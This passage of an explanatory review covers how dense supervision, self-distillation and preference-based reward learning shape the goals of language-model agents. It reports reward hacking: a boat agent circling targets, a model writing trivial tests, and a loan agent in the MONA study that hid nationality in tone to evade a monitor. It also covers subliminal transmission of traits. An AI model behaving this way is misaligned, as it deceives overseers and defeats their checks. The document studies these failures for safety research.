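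On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the token scores into one number per answer. It beat GRPO but did worse than the full method, so both the feedback and the scoring of single tokens contributed.

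Error messages are also informative when every attempt fails and an outcome reward provides no signal. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one very hard problem at a time until it found a solution, which took a third as many attempts as sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model. The method needs a fairly capable model, though. It barely improved on GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older series.

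### Demonstrations as evidence about the goal

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the privileged information is an expert's demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret their method as inverse reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, as in training from human comparisons, the reward for an answer y is β log[p\*(y)/p₀(y)] up to a constant, where p\* is the best policy and p₀ is the current model. Normally p\* is unknown, but they assume that the model with a demonstration in its prompt is already close to it. If so, the reward for an answer is the sum of the token rewards from on-policy distillation, up to constants that don't affect the best policy.

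Earlier methods needed an explicit prior over reward functions to choose among the many that fit a demonstration. This method relies instead on the model's pretraining, which determines how the demonstration changes the model's other answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the assumption on a task where the model had to choose the right software tool for a request. It chose correctly 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. They also read 50 of the answers written with a demonstration and found valid reasoning in all of them. This supports the assumption for tasks with a clear right answer, but it doesn't show that a model would infer the right goal from an ambiguous demonstration.

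In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its training data ended. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly, compared with 80% after supervised training. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical answers without reasoning, self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while supervised training lowered it to 23.5%. Self-distillation also did less damage to earlier skills. However, it took about four times as long as supervised training, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on science questions after self-distillation than after supervised training.

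### Losing the doubts

A model that is given the solution has little reason to express doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this by counting ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to 100 mathematics problems.

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words per answer |
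|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The short, confident style of these answers makes sense only for someone who knows the solution, so training on them can hurt a model that has to work without it. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in the prompt, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55% to 20%. When they instead trained it on 800 correct answers written without help, it scored 51%. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions in the teacher's prompt also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

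Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the doubts was itself harmful by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than with self-distillation. This is the best evidence of a causal effect, but it can't separate the effect of doubt from the effects of whatever else a model does after writing "wait".

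In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation with full solutions lowered accuracy on competition problems for all five reasoning models they tested, with relative drops of 1% to 17%. They also used a 1.7-billion-parameter student to test whether privileged information caused the drop.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
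|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, same prompt as the student | 39.2% |
| The same larger model, with the solution in its prompt | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student, with the solution in its prompt | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when its prompt didn't include the solution. The training answers were equally short in every case, so their length can't explain the difference.

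Kaur and colleagues looked for *forks*, points in an answer where the teacher's most likely next token has a probability below 25%. In the long reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter model, forks fell from a median of 8.3% of tokens to 3.5% when the prompt included the solution. In one answer that eventually turned out right, the teacher with the solution scored the word "but" at −12.70, which means it gave the word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. The student may need to change direction to find a solution that the teacher already has.

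The damage appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they wasted fewer tokens. Kaur and colleagues note that their measurements don't prove that losing forks caused the decline.

### Why other experiments found gains

These results seem to contradict the three original papers, but differences between the experiments may explain much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues trained on answers that the student wrote with its long reasoning turned off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same, performance no longer declined, but it didn't improve either. Zhao and colleagues also limited how much any single vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss, because words such as reasoning connectives otherwise outweighed the mathematical ones. Without the limit, performance collapsed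 during training.

Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt matters less on narrow tasks, where a model can learn to solve familiar problems without hesitating. Hübotter and colleagues used chemistry questions of only six types, and they trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, holding back half of the checks for the test. Kim and colleagues trained models on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems with much shorter answers, but with 512, GRPO overtook it. On the unfamiliar problems of AIME 2024, self-distillation made the model worse than before training, and the drop was largest when it had trained on only a few problems.

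### Referring to a solution that isn't there

Some students learn to act as if they had the privileged information. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that a model wrote "the reference solution says" in the middle of an answer, though its prompt contained no solution. Such references became more frequent over 100 steps of training, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder form, in which students began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

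Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the objective. For the forward KL divergence, they prove that

self-distillation loss = loss against the average teacher + I(Y; C)

Here the *average teacher* is the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that might have been in its prompt. I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, given the problem and the answer so far. It measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on the solution, which the student isn't given.

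Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions, one starting with algebra and one with a diagram, and the teacher always starts the way the solution in its prompt does. The student does best by starting each way half the time. Its loss at that token is then log 2, or about 0.69, whichever solution the teacher has. Training can't remove this loss if the student can't tell which solution is in the teacher's prompt.

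This extra term is the same for every student, so by itself it doesn't change which student is best. Yang and colleagues argue that the harm comes from individual updates. An update based on the algebra solution pushes the student toward algebra, and one based on the diagram pushes it back. If each training problem comes with only one solution, no other update on that problem offsets the push, and a large network can memorize which solution goes with it. In their experiments, the divergence between teacher and student stopped falling early under self-distillation but kept falling with a separate teacher that had the same prompt as the student.

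### Do the token scores track success?

A teacher's score for a token measures how much the privileged information changes the model's prediction, whereas credit assignment requires measuring how much the token changes the chance of success. The two agree in one ideal case. Suppose a token comes next in 60% of the attempts that go on to succeed and in 30% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, choosing it doubles the odds of success, and the logarithm of 60/30 measures its contribution. This ratio is similar to the one Meulemans and colleagues used for the key and the door. But a prompt containing a solution gives the probabilities of a model that has just read that solution, not the model's probabilities in attempts that will succeed.

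In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are still useful. A separate language model read each attempt by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and wrote two explanations, one helpful and one plausible but misleading. A token's score was the difference between its log-probability with the helpful explanation in the prompt and its log-probability with the misleading one. They averaged the scores over each answer and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

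On AIME 2025 problems the AUC was 0.505, where guessing would give 0.5. The explanations did contain useful information, because a separate judge with the same material picked the better of two answers about 94% of the time, but the model's token probabilities didn't reflect it. Nguyen and colleagues also tried explanations written for a different attempt at the same problem, in case the scores mainly measured how closely an answer matched its own description. The scores were still unreliable.

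They then added the scores to the outcome reward in five ways, with limits on the size of the scores or penalties for moving away from the starting model. The five versions reached 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for the outcome reward alone. In a separate run, the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain received 57% to 71% of the total credit, counting positive and negative credit alike.

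The same test gave a different result for biology questions, where the teacher's prompt contained only the correct answer. The AUC was 0.92 for a Qwen3 model without long reasoning and 0.81 with it. Self-distillation raised accuracy on 50 new questions from 31.5% to 58.3% in the first case and from 26.3% to 54.3% in the second. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the AUC before training.

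A low AUC is a good reason not to use the scores, but a high one doesn't guarantee they will help. In Li and colleagues' experiments with separate teachers, the teacher that taught its student nothing had an AUC of 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.73 of the teacher that succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful teacher's token scores partly cancel out when combined into an update, but they haven't tested this.

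### Letting the outcome set the direction

Yang and colleagues propose to let the outcome decide whether a token becomes more or less likely and to let the teacher affect only the size of the change. If A is the answer's advantage under GRPO, each token gets the weight

wₜ = [π(yₜ | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]^sign(A)

The trainer limits this weight to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies A by it. Suppose the privileged information doubles a token's probability. In a right answer, the ratio is 2 and the weight is 1.2, so the token gets 20% more credit. In a wrong answer, the ratio is inverted to 0.5 and the weight is 0.8, so the token gets 20% less blame. Since the weight is always positive, the teacher can't cause a token to be rewarded in a wrong answer or punished in a right one.

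They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can process images and tested it on five sets of visual reasoning problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Self-distillation from worked solutions | 52.5% |
| GRPO and self-distillation, losses added | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| GRPO with the teacher's weights | 56.2% |

Adding the two losses did worse than GRPO alone, which fits the failures Nguyen and colleagues saw when they added token scores to an outcome reward. None of their five versions used Yang and colleagues' multiplication rule.

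The teacher has surprisingly little influence in this method. The published algorithm mixes the weighted advantage with the ordinary one, in equal parts at first, so the teacher can change a token's credit by at most 10%. The weighted advantage's share then falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, and the rest of training is ordinary GRPO. It isn't obvious why such a brief adjustment would produce a 2.3-point gain, and the result comes from one model. Like GRPO but unlike self-distillation, the method learns nothing from a problem where every attempt fails.

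Other repairs restrict the teacher. A teacher that changes along with the student can reinforce the student's growing confidence. Kim and colleagues kept the teacher frozen because they found that even slow updates to it worsened the loss of accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues got slightly better results on programming with a slowly changing teacher than with a frozen one, but training eventually collapsed when the teacher was unrestrained.

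### How much the teacher needs to know

A teacher may not need a complete solution. When Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer instead, reasoning models lost less accuracy on long answers but also gained less on short ones. Yang and colleagues also gave their teacher only the final answer.

The solution in the teacher's prompt may not need to be for the problem the student is solving. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yuki Ichihara and colleagues that put a worked solution to a different problem in the teacher's prompt. Much of the gain from self-distillation remained, even when the researchers corrupted the solution. Such a solution can't show where the student went wrong, but it may prompt the model to write in the style of a worked solution, which the student then learns to do without the prompt. If so, part of the improvement comes from a change of style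 rather than better credit assignment.

That can't explain every result. The model that learned about recent disasters could answer none of the questions beforehand, so the content of the teacher's prompt must have mattered. The prompt's content also mattered in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, where the student reached 39.9% when the teacher had only error messages and other program output, 42.6% when it had only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it had both. In mathematics, where the model may already have most of the skills it needs, a gain over GRPO is weaker evidence that the teacher's scores identified the right steps. Training the same model with solutions to unrelated problems would show how much of the gain depends on the solution.

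## 2016–2026: how denser supervision changes the goals a system learns

Feedback on every step affects which goal a system learns, not only how fast it learns. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. They wanted it to finish laps quickly, but it drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. With a reward only for finishing, the agent would have gained nothing by circling, though it might never have learned to race. Researchers have since argued both that denser supervision prevents such outcomes and that it causes them.

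### What a distant reward leaves open

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the top of a mountain 15 kilometers away. If training somehow succeeds, the robot may have learned to walk there, or it may have found a bug in the physics simulator that flings it across the map. Both earn the same reward. If the trainer instead scores the position of the robot's feet at every step, little except walking will score well. Some AI safety researchers conclude that the risk depends on how far the search for a policy can stray from what the designer had in mind, and that frequent guidance limits how far it strays.

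One reply is that a robot starting from nothing would almost never reach the summit, whether by walking or by cheating. Where sparse rewards do work, something else, such as pretraining or the rules of a game, has already narrowed the search. Even then, the system's behavior can be hard to predict. Someone reading the source code of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board games, could predict that it will probably win at chess, but not how.

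Dense feedback also narrows the search only to what the supervisor favors. A second robot that learned to imitate the first one's every movement would have very dense supervision, but if the first robot exploited the bug, the second would too.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research nonprofit Ought, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand and check. When a question is about, for example, whether a policy will turn out well in 30 years, people can't wait for the outcome, so they can supervise only the reasoning. When outcomes are available, a system optimized for them has an incentive to game the measurement. Uesato and colleagues' results from the same year fit this concern, since their model trained on final answers more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning.

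### Rewarding steps for their foreseeable benefits

A supervisor who checks every step can still miss a harmful plan made up of steps that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

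whereas a MONA agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer predicts this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why it is a good step. The agent gains nothing by corrupting a later reward, because later rewards aren't part of what it maximizes when choosing the current action.

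Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with two steps. In the first task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rewarded the test cases for being correct, and the program earned more reward the more tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

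In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances favorably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationalities didn't affect its performance.

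The third task took place in a small grid world, where a camera ended the episode once it detected a box falling into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Its overseer was the value function of a policy that already behaved well. When the researchers added noise to these values, the agent had to look several steps ahead to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, it succeeded without blocking the camera at some planning horizons.

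These experiments are limited evidence that denser rewards change what an agent learns, because both agents in the two language tasks received the same rewards at the same steps. Unlike the other agent, the MONA agent ignored the reward for the second step when learning its first. Density matters indirectly, because an agent that looks only one step ahead usually needs feedback on that step.

The source of the step rewards matters too. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide on each rewritten application and used its decision to score the rewriting. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, since this now raised its immediate score. *Math-Shepherd* also derives its step labels from outcomes, by counting how many sampled continuations reach the right answer. Such rewards are dense, but they favor whatever leads to a high final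 score, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

MONA gives up some performance by design. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

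It also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. An agent could also flatter a user to get a high rating in a single step.

### People reward progress

MONA's overseers score how promising a step is. People also tend to do this when the learner interprets their answers differently. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 assumes that a person compares two clips by the rewards within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. They call this shortfall *regret*. If actions have predictable results,

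regret = V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)]

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the older model predicts people will choose each one half the time. The value at the start is −5. It rises to −3 in the first clip and falls to −7 in the second, so the regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

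Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people's choices in a simple delivery game. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned the rules, played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

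The regret model predicted these choices better than the older model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the older model and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. A more direct test supports the idea that people consider where a clip leads. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

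With fewer than about 100 choices to learn from, the regret model also produced rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. A wrong assumption about people's choices therefore did little harm in this game once there was enough data. The participants also knew exactly what every event was worth, which is rarely true of people who judge an AI system's work.

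Another option is to get people to express preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) investigates how to do this.

### How a small confusion can ruin a policy

If people's choices reflect progress and the learner treats them as evidence of reward, it can mistake a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe this as a mixture of reward and value. Apart from its scale and an added constant, the learned reward is

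r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

where r is the true reward and β measures how much value has leaked into it. They show that even a small β can be disastrous, using an example with three states. The following version puts it in the hospital.

The robot waits at the pharmacy, where an order has a 1% chance of arriving each minute. When one arrives, the robot spends a minute in the ward's doorway, where it gets in people's way and receives a reward of −1. In the next minute it hands over the medicine at the bedside, for a reward of 100, and returns to the pharmacy. It can also stay in the doorway for any number of minutes.

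A round trip takes an average of 102 minutes, including 100 minutes waiting for an order. The robot earns 99 per trip, or 0.97 per minute. If it stays in the doorway forever, it earns −1 per minute, which is the worst possible result.

The doorway still has a high value because a robot there is on average 100 minutes ahead of one at the pharmacy, and each of those minutes is worth 0.97. The last column of the table shows what the robot would learn if value made up only 5% of the mixture.

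| State | True reward | Value relative to the pharmacy | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doorway | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Bedside | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The learned reward for the bedside is almost exactly right and still far higher than the reward for the doorway. But the robot can be at the bedside for only one minute in 102, while it can stay in the doorway all the time.

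| Policy | True reward per minute | Learned reward per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Make deliveries | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Stay in the doorway | −1 | 3.9 |

A robot that maximizes the learned reward therefore stops in the doorway with its first box and never delivers it. In this example, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to cause this. The threshold would be about 13% if orders arrived every 15 minutes on average and a delivery were worth only 20. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any share of value, however small, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst under the true reward if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

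They also show how value can get into the reward. Suppose people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each clip and the value of the state where it ends. Two clips start in the same state and last one step, with one ending in state s₁ and the other in s₂. The reward at the start is the same for both, so it cancels out, and people prefer the first clip with probability

σ(V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₂))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The standard reward model predicts

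σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂))

With enough comparisons linking all the states, the two match only if r̂ equals V\* plus a constant, so the learned reward is actually the value function. The hospital robot would then stay in the doorway if a delivery were worth more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward would be a mixture of reward and value.

The theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, and a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture. Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem where the system can rarely return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in states that lead to them. In a video from Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge climbs to the top of a ladder and stays there. The frozen reward model had given it high rewards for climbing. This looks like the robot in the doorway, although a single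 video can't show how often it happens.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually extend the time. A system that learned from therapists' choices might treat each short exercise as a success in itself. It could then get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would stop coming.

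### When the confusion is harmless

Adding value to a reward is safe if the agent gains or loses only the *change* in value, as the shaping theorem requires. The hospital robot would then gain 97.1 on entering the doorway and lose 99.0 on returning from the bedside to the pharmacy. While it stood in the doorway, the value wouldn't change, so it would earn only the true reward of −1 per minute. The learned reward breaks this rule because it adds the doorway's value again every minute.

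When two clips start in the same state, subtracting that state's value from both leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so comparing them can't show which kind of reward is right. In Marklund and colleagues' analysis, the reward model gives each state a fixed score, so it can't represent a change in value from one state to the next and learns each state's value instead.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied reward models that score actions. If people choose by regret, such a model learns the advantage of each action under the best policy. Using these scores as rewards amounts to potential-based shaping with the ideal potential. The best action in every state therefore scores 0, and the best policy still maximizes the agent's total reward.

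The learned scores are approximate, though, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine where zero is. If every score is 0.1 too high, the agent can keep earning reward by looping without finishing, while if every score is 0.1 too low, the agent has a reason to end the episode as soon as possible, even by failing.

Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, the two performed differently in 75. The researchers had used the sign of the best loop's total score to predict which would do better, and they were right in 73 of those 75. Including clips that continue past the end of an episode, when nothing more can happen, moved the best scores closer to 0 and reduced the problem.

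Taking the highest-scoring action also protects the hospital robot. From the doorway, it would compare a learned reward of 3.9 for staying with 99.95 for going to the bedside, and make the delivery. Even if it had mistaken the whole value function for the reward, it would compare 97.1 with 99.0 and still deliver. A MONA agent is safe here for the same reason, since the overseer's approval is an estimate of value and the agent never adds it up over time.

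Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train chat models to maximize the score of a single response, without adding up scores over a conversation, so interpreting the scores as advantages is harmless. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that adds up scores for progress over a hundred turns.

### Traits that come with a teacher's scores

A teacher model can pass on traits that nobody chose to teach, whereas people who reward progress at least know what they are rewarding. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on those numbers. The student began to prefer owls too. The same process could pass on misaligned behavior. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for animal preferences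 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the teacher and student usually begin as copies of the same model. Training the teacher to have the preference changes its weights slightly. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated subject, its weights tend to move in a similar direction, so it can acquire the preference too.

The numbers in this experiment were ordinary training examples, as in behavior cloning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared this with on-policy distillation. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned the preferred animal. The teacher then supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. These students acquired the preference more consistently and with less training than students trained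 on the numbers. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

Density itself matters in this comparison. The teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including the names of animals that don't appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point and left out 43 animal names, the effect shrank drastically but didn't disappear. Filtering the text can't remove a preference in the probabilities. A program that only checks whether an answer is right doesn't contain such a preference, so it can't transmit one.

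How much this matters in practice is less clear. Most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used models with 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Preferences did pass between models with different starting weights, but usually much more weakly. Nature Asia, summarizing the 2026 *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' study, notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism remains unclear.

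In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile when students learned from numbers. They trained small adapters for a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With one size of adapter, the model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference by training all the weights of a small model, so the adapter isn't always necessary.

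### What denser feedback doesn't fix

Process supervision relies on the written steps showing how a system reaches its answer. The loan agent's rewritten applications didn't show this, because they conveyed nationality without mentioning it.

The signal there was flawed because it penalized mentioning nationality rather than using it. Applying such a penalty to every sentence would make the supervision denser but would not fix that flaw.

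A reward can also be accurate throughout training and still teach the wrong goal. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes this problem, *goal misgeneralization*, from rewards that are wrong to begin with. An agent that plans ahead relies on its learned value function to judge plans it hasn't tried, and that function may differ from the reward in new situations. In the essay's human example, many people avoid an addictive drug that their brain would find rewarding, because they have learned to regard addiction as bad.

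The essay also describes a tradeoff in when to stop training. An agent whose goals are fitted too closely to a flawed reward exploits the flaws, but stopping earlier makes its goals depend more on what it happened to learn first. Denser supervision would probably speed up the fitting, which helps if the signal is accurate. If the signal is flawed, the agent may find the flaws sooner, as happened with rubrics scored by a weak judge.

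If a model's grader always agrees with its users, the model could learn either to serve the users or to please the grader, and it would behave the same way in training. More frequent scores from the same grader could rule out some harmful strategies, but they wouldn't distinguish between these two goals, and the model could learn to please the grader at every step.
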